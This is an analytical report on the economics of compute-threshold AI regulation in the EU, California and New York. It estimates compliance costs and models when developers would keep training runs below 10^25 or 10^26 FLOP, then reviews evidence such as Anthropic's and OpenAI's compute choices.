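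California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Each developer must explain in general terms what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Both states also exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from their public-records laws. The exemptions keep these records from journalists and competitors, but they don't stop hackers. CCIA and two other business groups warned California's legislators that the summaries could attract criminals and foreign governments. New York will also ask privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did in the past five years, which some investors may dislike.

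The expected cost of a leak is its probability multiplied by the damage. For example, a hypothetical 1% chance of losing $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million, about 15 times the annual staff cost implied by the Commerce Department's estimate. A company facing a risk like that could reasonably object to a form that takes only a few weeks to fill in.

A developer that publishes a safety framework can also be fined for breaking it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so breaking one promise could cost a large developer about as much as The Future Society's whole estimate. The business groups complained that a company might be fined this much for a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, since an investigation may take longer.

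The law addresses some of these worries. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, a developer can amend an incident report when it learns more, and an inaccurate statement doesn't break the law if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. New York's law also gives private citizens no new right to sue. But a published promise could still help someone who sued on other grounds, and a careful company will have its lawyers read every sentence before publishing it.

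The duties also take up the time of people who are hard to replace. The Future Society estimated that two safety researchers would cost about €425,000 a year each, but if a company can't find a third, the main loss is the work that those two have to put off. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds could draw safety staff away from more immediate risks. Deadlines can make this worse. The proposed federal rule, for example, would have given a company 14 days to fix an incomplete filing, and the people who knew the answers might well have been busy preparing a release.

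Delay could be the largest cost. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation would take four months at 10^25 FLOP and more than five at 10^26, but it counted only the salaries. The release may not slip if the developer can do this work while still training and refining the model. If the work comes at the end, the cost rises quickly. For a model that would earn €10 million a month, three days of lost earnings would exceed the entire €981,000.

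In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, one of the sponsors of New York's law, gave an example of how safety testing affects competition. One company spends six months on testing, while its rival spends three, launches first and takes some of the first company's customers. The first company then cuts its own testing to three months. Bores concluded that the law should set minimum standards for everyone, so that no company loses by being careful.

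This works well between two companies above the threshold, because neither gains a lead if both have to wait a month. But a competitor just below the threshold is exempt and can launch while the others finish their tests. How much a company loses by waiting therefore depends on whether a smaller model could win the same customers. It also depends on the law, and none of the American state laws requires a minimum testing period.

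A filing can also lead to more questions. The Commerce Department's proposal listed the topics it would ask about but let the department add others. In New York, the office that receives incident reports may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue the company for breaking the law. Companies that notify regulators of a merger also risk having a routine form start an investigation. Cohere worried that models above a compute threshold would attract regulators' attention even when they were no more dangerous than models below it. Developers of well-known models already get plenty of that attention, so a filing probably matters more to a company that regulators have never heard of.

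Compliance may also bring benefits that offset part of these costs. The Future Society argued that compliance can improve a developer's reputation and help it sell to other businesses. That is plausible for customers such as banks and hospitals, which are regulated themselves, but the study did not estimate the size of the benefits.

### Why smaller developers pay proportionally more

The Future Society's estimates of compliance cost as a share of investment fall steeply as models get larger, because most of the compliance work is nearly the same for any model. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, investment rises 33-fold, from €61 million to about €2 billion, while the compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold, from €824,000 to €1.4 million. The share would therefore be 19 times as high for a developer at 10^24 as for one at 10^26.

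The real gap may be wider. The Future Society counted the full €360,000 for documentation and quality management for each model, but a company can probably reuse most of its procedures. A developer that releases five models a year could pay €72,000 for each, while a startup with one model has to pay the whole amount. The startup is also less likely to have staff lawyers, and a $1 million penalty would hurt it more.

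No current law imposes the heavier duties on every developer at 10^24 FLOP, where the share reaches 1.34%. The American states' revenue limits also spare small developers most of the burden, but they leave some powerful models with light oversight. The business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a model as capable as much larger developers' models.

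The EU relies on the high cost of compute to keep small companies below its threshold, and that protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. If the cost of hardware and energy for a given amount of training fell to a tenth of The Future Society's 2023 figures, and staff costs stayed the same, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would require an investment of about €61 million instead of €234 million. The same €981,000 of compliance work would then rise from 0.42% of the investment to 1.6%.

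## What does it cost to stay below the line, and when does it pay?

A developer can avoid most of these costs by keeping its model under the threshold, either by training a smaller model, waiting for methods that need less compute, or distilling a larger model. For a leading company, any of these would usually cost far more than complying. But a company whose planned run is only slightly over the threshold loses very little by trimming it, and could do so to avoid even a light duty.

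### Training a smaller model

A scaling law predicts how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of data it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A and B set how much loss comes from limited parameters and limited data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow. The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the only part that extra compute can remove.

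If a developer always divides its compute, C, between parameters and data to minimize loss, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). Hoffmann's team found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which makes the combined exponent about −0.154. Halving compute therefore raises the reducible loss by 11%, since 2^0.154 is about 1.11. Cutting compute by 10% raises the reducible loss by only 1.6%, while cutting it by 90% raises it by 42%.

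At 10^25 FLOP, the best model under this formula has about 117 billion parameters, is trained on 14 trillion tokens and has a loss of 1.845. Only 0.155 of that loss is reducible. With half the compute, the loss is 1.863, about 1% higher. These figures are extrapolations, since the team trained all its own models with less than 10^24 FLOP.

Even a 1% rise in loss can come with a noticeable drop in the abilities customers pay for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores to place models on a common scale of capability. On that scale, halving the training compute lowers a model's capability by about 0.12 units, while better methods add about 0.3 units a year to models trained with the same compute. A developer that halves its compute therefore ends up with a model roughly five months behind the one it could have built.

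This is an average over many tasks. Compute predicts average performance much better than performance on any one task, according to a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service. A company that wants a model only for translating contracts, say, might lose nothing it cares about by training a smaller one.

### Waiting for better algorithms

The developer could also wait until it can build the model it wanted with less compute. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g every year, a developer that cuts its compute by a factor of k has to wait

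t = ln k / ln g years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the developer halves its compute (k = 2) and g is 3, the wait is 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

Nobody knows g very precisely. In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates and got about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli was mainly interested in the compute needed to run a model, which may fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train one. The main source for the 2.5 estimate, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on falling prices for using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

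The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year, and published estimates of the yearly factor run from 1.1 to 300. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests the factor might be 60.

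| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Wait after halving compute | Wait after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 17.7 months | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 2.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

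The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach's low figure leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. A developer that waits gets better data as well as better algorithms, so 1.6 is probably too low for this purpose. MIRI's figure is based on the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. That is close to what a developer below the threshold wants to know, but another company has often already reached that level with a much larger run. The developer may be learning from that company's results, or even from its model's outputs.

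The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave like this, a developer that keeps its compute fixed for years will miss gains that appear only in larger runs. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so this pattern may not hold near the legal thresholds.

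One developer may also need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). The paper attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithms that everyone shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Waiting therefore works much better for a company that is willing to stay behind the frontier.

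The formula gives the time until a company can build the model it originally planned, but a company that wants to lead must also keep up with rivals that will be using the same new algorithms with more compute. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that starts with half its rivals' compute and stays just below a fixed threshold will have a tenth as much as they do after one year and a fiftieth after two.

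### Distillation and post-training

Distillation can save time if somebody has already trained a good large model to act as the "teacher". In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

Modern models need to do many more things, and the savings across all of them appear to be smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up through distillation. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for narrow abilities.

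DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, shows the difference. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters still scored 93% on MATH but only 49% on GPQA, so a developer who looked only at MATH could conclude that it had lost almost nothing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores fell to 84% and 34%.

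Other evidence suggests that developers can get similar results with several times less training compute. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The smaller model does worse, though, on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

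The distillation step itself can take very little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9 = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. But the students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were already pre-trained, so the result depended on that earlier training run as well as on R1's.

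A leading developer has no better model to learn from. It can train a large model to act as the teacher, but then it has to pay for the large run and usually takes on the duties that come with it. A follower can learn from another developer's model if it can get access. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Developers can limit that access by keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to selected customers.

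Post-training can produce large gains, but it has limits too. A 2025 analysis listed by Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Models usually learn this kind of reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a company that distils a reasoning model will probably still have to do some of this itself. The laws also count post-training compute, which Erben and colleagues report was about 20% of the training compute DeepSeek used for R1. They think the best models still need extensive pre-training.

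### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months can be very expensive for a leading developer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter in early 2026, or about 40% a month. If this growth had started a month later, Anthropic would have earned about $1 billion less during the quarter.

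Much of that growth might have happened without a new model, and revenue isn't profit. But suppose a late model cost the company only a hundredth of that amount. The loss would still be $10 million for one month, about seven times the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for complying with strict European rules at 10^26 FLOP. (A euro counts as a dollar in these comparisons, since the difference is too small to matter.)

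Leading developers also have little time to spare. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. At Tadepalli's rate of progress, a leader that halved its compute and waited nine months would be selling a worse model than its customers could download for free. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need a clear lead in performance to keep growing as they have, because many customers would gladly switch to a cheaper open model.

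A company that competes on price has less to lose, because its customers already accept a model somewhat behind the frontier and few would leave if it fell another month behind. If complying delayed a leader's release by a month, the $10 million would count as a cost of complying.

### The price of a training run

A developer saves money on chips by training a smaller model. NVIDIA's H100, a common choice, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typically used for training. In practice it might achieve 40% of that, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million at $2 an hour.

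Two dollars an hour is now a low price for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. By 28 November, an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At $2.74 to $2.95, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million. NVIDIA's newer B200 performs about 2.25 times as many operations as an H100 but rents for $9.52 an hour, so the same run would cost $29 million.

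Prices could move either way. SemiAnalysis described a 40% rise in H100 rents earlier in 2026, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. A company with a cheap long-term contract might still pay about $2. The calculations below therefore use $14 million, with $20 million as the current price.

Both figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI points out that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A developer that planned a smaller model might need fewer experiments.

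### The break-even burden

A simple model can show how burdensome a reporting duty has to be before a developer prefers to stay below the threshold. The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much developers value extra compute.

Suppose a model trained with C operations is worth v ln C to its developer, where v is a number that sets how much the developer values capability. Each doubling of compute then adds the same amount of value, which fits the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If compute costs p dollars per FLOP, the developer's profit without any duty is

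v ln C − pC

The developer adds compute until one more operation is worth what it costs, which happens when v/C = p, so its ideal run is v/p. If the threshold is T and the ideal run is kT, then v = pkT. For example, k = 2 means that the developer would like to use twice the threshold.

Now add a duty that costs a fixed amount, F, for any run above T. If the developer goes ahead with its ideal run, it earns

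v ln(kT) − pkT − F

If it stops just below the threshold, it earns

v ln T − pT

By stopping, the developer loses v ln k in value, saves p(k − 1)T in compute and avoids F. Replacing v with pkT shows that it does better by staying below only if

F > pT(k ln k − k + 1)

The right-hand side is the break-even burden. For a developer that wants to use twice the European threshold, the part in brackets is 2 × 0.693 − 2 + 1 = 0.386. Multiplying this by $14 million gives a break-even burden of $5.4 million. A duty that costs €1 million wouldn't change this developer's plans, but one that costs $6 million would.

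The calculation can also start from a given duty and give the largest ideal run that the duty would keep below the threshold, as a multiple of that threshold.

| Cost of the duty (F) | 10^25 FLOP at $14 million | 10^25 FLOP at $20 million | 10^26 FLOP at $140 million | 10^26 FLOP at $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| $10 million | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
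| $100 million | 6.8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

At the lower price, a reporting duty that costs $1 million keeps developers below the European threshold if they want up to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the American threshold, the same duty holds back only those that want up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have less reason to stay below the higher threshold because giving up a tenth of a much larger run means losing compute worth more money.

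Economists call a jump in cost like this a notch. Developers whose ideal runs fall between the threshold and the multiple of it shown in the table would all stop just below the threshold, and nobody would train a model slightly above it. Suppose developers' ideal runs were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If complying with the reporting duty at the European threshold cost $1 million, about 15% of these developers would stay below the threshold. The share would rise to 38% at $10 million and 83% at $100 million.

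A developer that wants to exceed the European threshold by 10% loses only about $68,000 by staying below it, because the last operations in its ideal run would have been worth barely more than they cost. The loss rises quickly with larger cuts. A developer that wants ten times the threshold would stay below it only if the duty cost about $196 million. Keeping a run as large as Grok-3's below the American threshold would take a duty that costs about $480 million.

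Staying below the threshold also becomes less worthwhile as training plans grow. A developer that wants to use 1.4 times the European threshold in training compute this year will want seven times the threshold next year if its plans grow at the same pace as the frontier. A reporting duty that costs $1 million could keep it below the threshold this year, but next year the duty would have to cost $107 million. The developer would reduce the compute for one model and then cross the threshold anyway, probably without changing its research.

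The model treats F as a new cost each time, but a company that has already crossed the line can reuse its framework and staff, so the extra cost of another large model may be close to zero.

### If the value function is wrong

The logarithm is a guess about how quickly the value of extra compute declines. If value rose with the square root of compute, the break-even burden would be pT(√k − 1)². With a run of 10^25 FLOP costing $14 million, the three duties would then keep developers below the threshold if they would otherwise want up to 1.6, 3.4 and 13 times that amount of compute. If value levelled off faster, in proportion to −1/C, the burden would be pT(k − 1)² and the multiples would fall to 1.3, 1.8 and 3.7.

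Among developers with the same ideal run, those whose returns to extra compute fall slowly avoid the duty more readily. The part of that run above the threshold is worth only a little more to them than it costs, so they give it up easily. If returns fall quickly, the operations just above the threshold are worth much more than they cost, so the developer has more reason to keep them.

A smooth curve also leaves out the reward for having the best model. Suppose a leading developer that stayed below the threshold had a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in business. That expected loss adds $50 million to the break-even burden. Even a reporting duty that cost $10 million would then not change the developer's choice, however small the cut in compute. The original figures still apply to a company with no lead to protect.

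Some companies also can't afford their ideal run, or can't get enough chips for it. They stop while extra compute is still worth more than its price, so cutting further hurts them more than the formula implies. But they may have trouble finding the money for F, and a startup that can't pay for compliance can't train the larger model, however valuable it would be.

The model at least still applies when developers differ greatly in efficiency. If one company's methods are e times as efficient as another's, its AI model is worth v ln(eC) = v ln e + v ln C. The extra term, v ln e, doesn't depend on C, so both companies choose the same size of run and have the same break-even burden, even though one ends up with a much better AI model.

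### The reward for efficiency research

Developers already have a strong reason to make models more efficient, and a reporting duty adds little to it. The critics' main concern is that a duty will draw researchers into this work. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, a method that produces the same model with half the compute saves $70 million. If the method also takes the run below the American threshold, the developer avoids the duty. Even at The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million for the duty, which is more than the American reporting duties are likely to cost, avoiding it adds only 2% to the saving. At current chip prices, the method saves $100 million and avoiding the duty adds 1.4%.

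The European threshold gives some developers a stronger incentive to stay below it. For a run just above 10^25 FLOP, halving the compute saves $7 million, and avoiding compliance costs of €981,000, The Future Society's estimate, adds 14% to that saving. If a startup had to spend €6.3 million on compliance, as in the example of a company that hires 20 people, avoiding the duty would add 90%, and the startup could well choose its research projects with the threshold in mind. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to make its training ten times as efficient to get below the European threshold. That would save $126 million in compute, and avoiding the €981,000 would add about 1%.

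Even these percentages apply only if the developer wants the same AI model for less money. In the model above, a developer that doubles its efficiency keeps its run the same size and gets a better AI model. It still crosses the threshold, so the reporting duty gives it no extra incentive to find the better method. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less on compute.

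Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of all the research effort to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If a 2% larger reward raised that total by 2%, efficiency would rise by about 2%. At 2.5-fold progress a year, the field would gain that much in about eight days anyway.

The commercial reward also extends well beyond one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A 1% saving would be worth nearly $100 million a quarter, about 70 times the €1.4 million cost of the duty.

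Developers would need efficiency gains even if they could easily afford chips. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains that each further improvement takes more compute than the last, so the field must keep getting more out of its hardware. Companies that can't get enough chips face the most pressure. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage pushes them to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while richer companies may prefer methods they trust. A company with a tenth of its rivals' compute has a much stronger reason to do this research than a €1.4 million duty could give it.

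A small reward could still tip the choice between two methods that are otherwise about equally good. Erben and colleagues warn that any legal definition of training compute encourages designs that satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. Such incentives could affect which kind of efficiency research a company prefers, even if the total amount of research hardly changes.

But a research programme can take years to produce results, and the threshold may move in the meantime. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must be lowered if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. If a laboratory spent two years learning to train a strong model with less than 10^25 FLOP, a higher threshold could make that work unnecessary, or a lower one could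 still cover the model.

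## Have developers changed course since the thresholds appeared?

No public evidence shows a developer cutting a training run, or redirecting its research, to stay below a legal threshold. Leading companies routinely train models above the European threshold. Where they have used less compute than outsiders expected, commercial and technical reasons explain it well. But outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to reveal small cuts. The US state and South Korean laws have also either applied for less than a year or not yet taken effect.

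### What avoidance would look like

If developers were trimming their training runs to avoid the duties, many models would sit just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Under the break-even model, if the European duties cost $1 million, there would be a gap between 1 and 1.4 times the threshold where no developer would choose to train a model.

A shift in research would more likely appear as a break in trend. Training compute might grow more slowly after a law took effect, or companies might move money from pre-training to other methods. But any change between the American order of October 2023 and the start of European enforcement in August 2026 falls within seven months of some legal milestone, so timing alone is weak evidence that a law caused it.

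The most direct evidence would be a developer's written statement that it changed course because of a threshold. Researchers have only begun to look for such statements. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the AI Act in model descriptions, user discussions and records of changes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It notes that little is known about how developers there are responding in practice. A search like this would miss a developer who trained a smaller model because of the Act but didn't say so.

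### How many models are above each threshold?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and it gave a compute figure for 25 of them. Each of the first four rows in the table below covers one doubling of compute.

| Estimated training compute | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
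| 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| More than 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | Grok-3 |
| No figure | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Epoch AI's list of models shows no sign of a gap above the European threshold. Six models fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including Mistral Large, Inflection-2 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The list also has no cluster just below the American threshold, because no models fall between GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. But Epoch AI made the list before the European duties began, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

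Nobody appears to have published a statistical test for bunching of AI models just below the thresholds, and these data couldn't support a convincing one. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is much larger than the gap a test would need to detect. In 90% of cases, the error is between a factor of 1.1 and a factor of 5. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth less than the European threshold, but the benchmark method estimates 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

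The same problem arises at the American threshold, where GPT-4.5 is below the line by one method and above it by another. The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP comes from benchmark scores. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI suggests that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip ran at 40% of its rated speed, the training run used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

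The list is also less complete below the threshold, because Epoch AI was looking for models above 10^25 FLOP and had no reason to collect every model just below. It did name 22 more that it thought were below but couldn't rule out. The size of this group mostly reflects how little developers publish, so it isn't good evidence of a cluster just below the threshold. The group includes models with no compute estimate at all, which Epoch AI suspected were large because they ranked well and their developers had the resources.

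A judgement call by Epoch AI decided which side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold Inflection-2.5 fell on. Inflection said the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. That guess is sensible, but a test for bunching depends on cases like this.

The European Commission should have better figures, since providers must estimate their compute to within 30%. But they only have to notify the Commission of models that reach the threshold, so the notifications could reveal a gap above 10^25 FLOP but not a cluster of models below it. To detect both, the Commission would have to ask for the figures of smaller models too.

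The largest training runs show no obvious break in trend. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the highest training compute so far in Epoch AI's database and finds that it was still growing exponentially in August 2026. But this measure can't fall, and it depends on one record-holder at a time, so the chart would look the same if every other developer stopped just below a threshold.

The number of models above a threshold would be a better test. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. This is only a forecast, but so many models passing it would be surprising if the duties were holding many developers back.

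Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. An actual count of 15 would be half the central projection but still within the range. Slower investment or better algorithms could easily cause a shortfall of that size.

### Why most Claude models are below 10^26 FLOP

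On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less compute than that. He also said that outsiders tended to overestimate Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

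California's law took effect in January, and that year a leading company released strong models that were mostly below the threshold. Several facts make it unlikely that the company was trying to avoid the threshold, although critics of thresholds would predict this pattern.

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended a stricter threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have planned its training runs to stay below 10^26, since the lower threshold would remove the benefit of doing so.

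David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, sees Anthropic's position differently. In remarks reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and could favour richer companies that can absorb the cost. He may be right, and Anthropic may benefit, but a company that can easily afford the duties and might even gain from them has little reason to avoid them.

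Avoidance also doesn't explain why some models used much less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that wanted to escape the American duties would stop just below the threshold, since cutting further would weaken its model without removing any more duties. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, keeping others below it would spare the company only those models' transparency reports. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP are probably above 10^25, and their developers would then face the heavier European duties.

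McCandlish didn't name the models or give their totals. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less. He had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, but lowered the estimate after McCandlish's statement. Even outsiders who follow these models closely can misjudge a model's training compute by enough to put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

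According to backslashN, McCandlish later explained that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning, which California also counts. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train any larger model from which a smaller one learned. If the smaller model's total leaves out the larger model's training, it would understate how much compute the smaller model's abilities required.

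On 30 November, Sacks criticised the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP and put the leading models at about 10^27. EconoTimes gives no source for that number. It happens to match an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* of the pre-training compute GPT-5 would have needed if OpenAI had continued its earlier rate of growth, which it did not.

Both statements could be true, because Sacks was talking about the leading models and McCandlish about most of Anthropic's. Each man was also arguing a point, Sacks that 10^25 was far below the frontier and McCandlish that 10^26 could miss capable models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks had complained in October that a draft bill would cover startups. Without published totals, outsiders can't tell how typical either figure is.

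### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI is the clearest example of a leading developer putting more effort into post-training. Its reasons appear to have been commercial, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

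In Epoch AI's round-number example, a company could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get a similar model. The $180 million saved is well over a hundred times the €1 million estimate for complying with strict European rules, so the company would want to make this change even without the law.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, compute and high-quality data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Epoch AI doesn't mention regulation among OpenAI's reasons.

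The dates also suggest that OpenAI wasn't trying to stay below an American threshold. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, President Trump had already revoked the federal order that January, and California's law wouldn't apply until 2026. OpenAI could have anticipated the state law, but it would have been using less compute to avoid duties that legislators were still negotiating.

The rival explanation for the shift towards post-training is that reasoning methods gave developers more capability for their money and smaller models are cheaper to run for customers, so developers would have made much the same choice without any compute threshold.

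Capability scores support this account. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, compares OpenAI's models on an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark results. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3, a reasoning model, scored 149, although their pre-training loss was almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, a sign of better pre-training, but scored only 137. OpenAI therefore had good reason to spend any additional money on reasoning.

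Companies also made the change at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If a law had caused the change, companies facing the same duties should have made it at closer to the same time.

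OpenAI has also kept making progress on pre-training. Its pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR. The acceleration began a month after California's law took effect and was the opposite of what critics feared. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's training runs grew, because better data or algorithms can lower the loss without extra compute.

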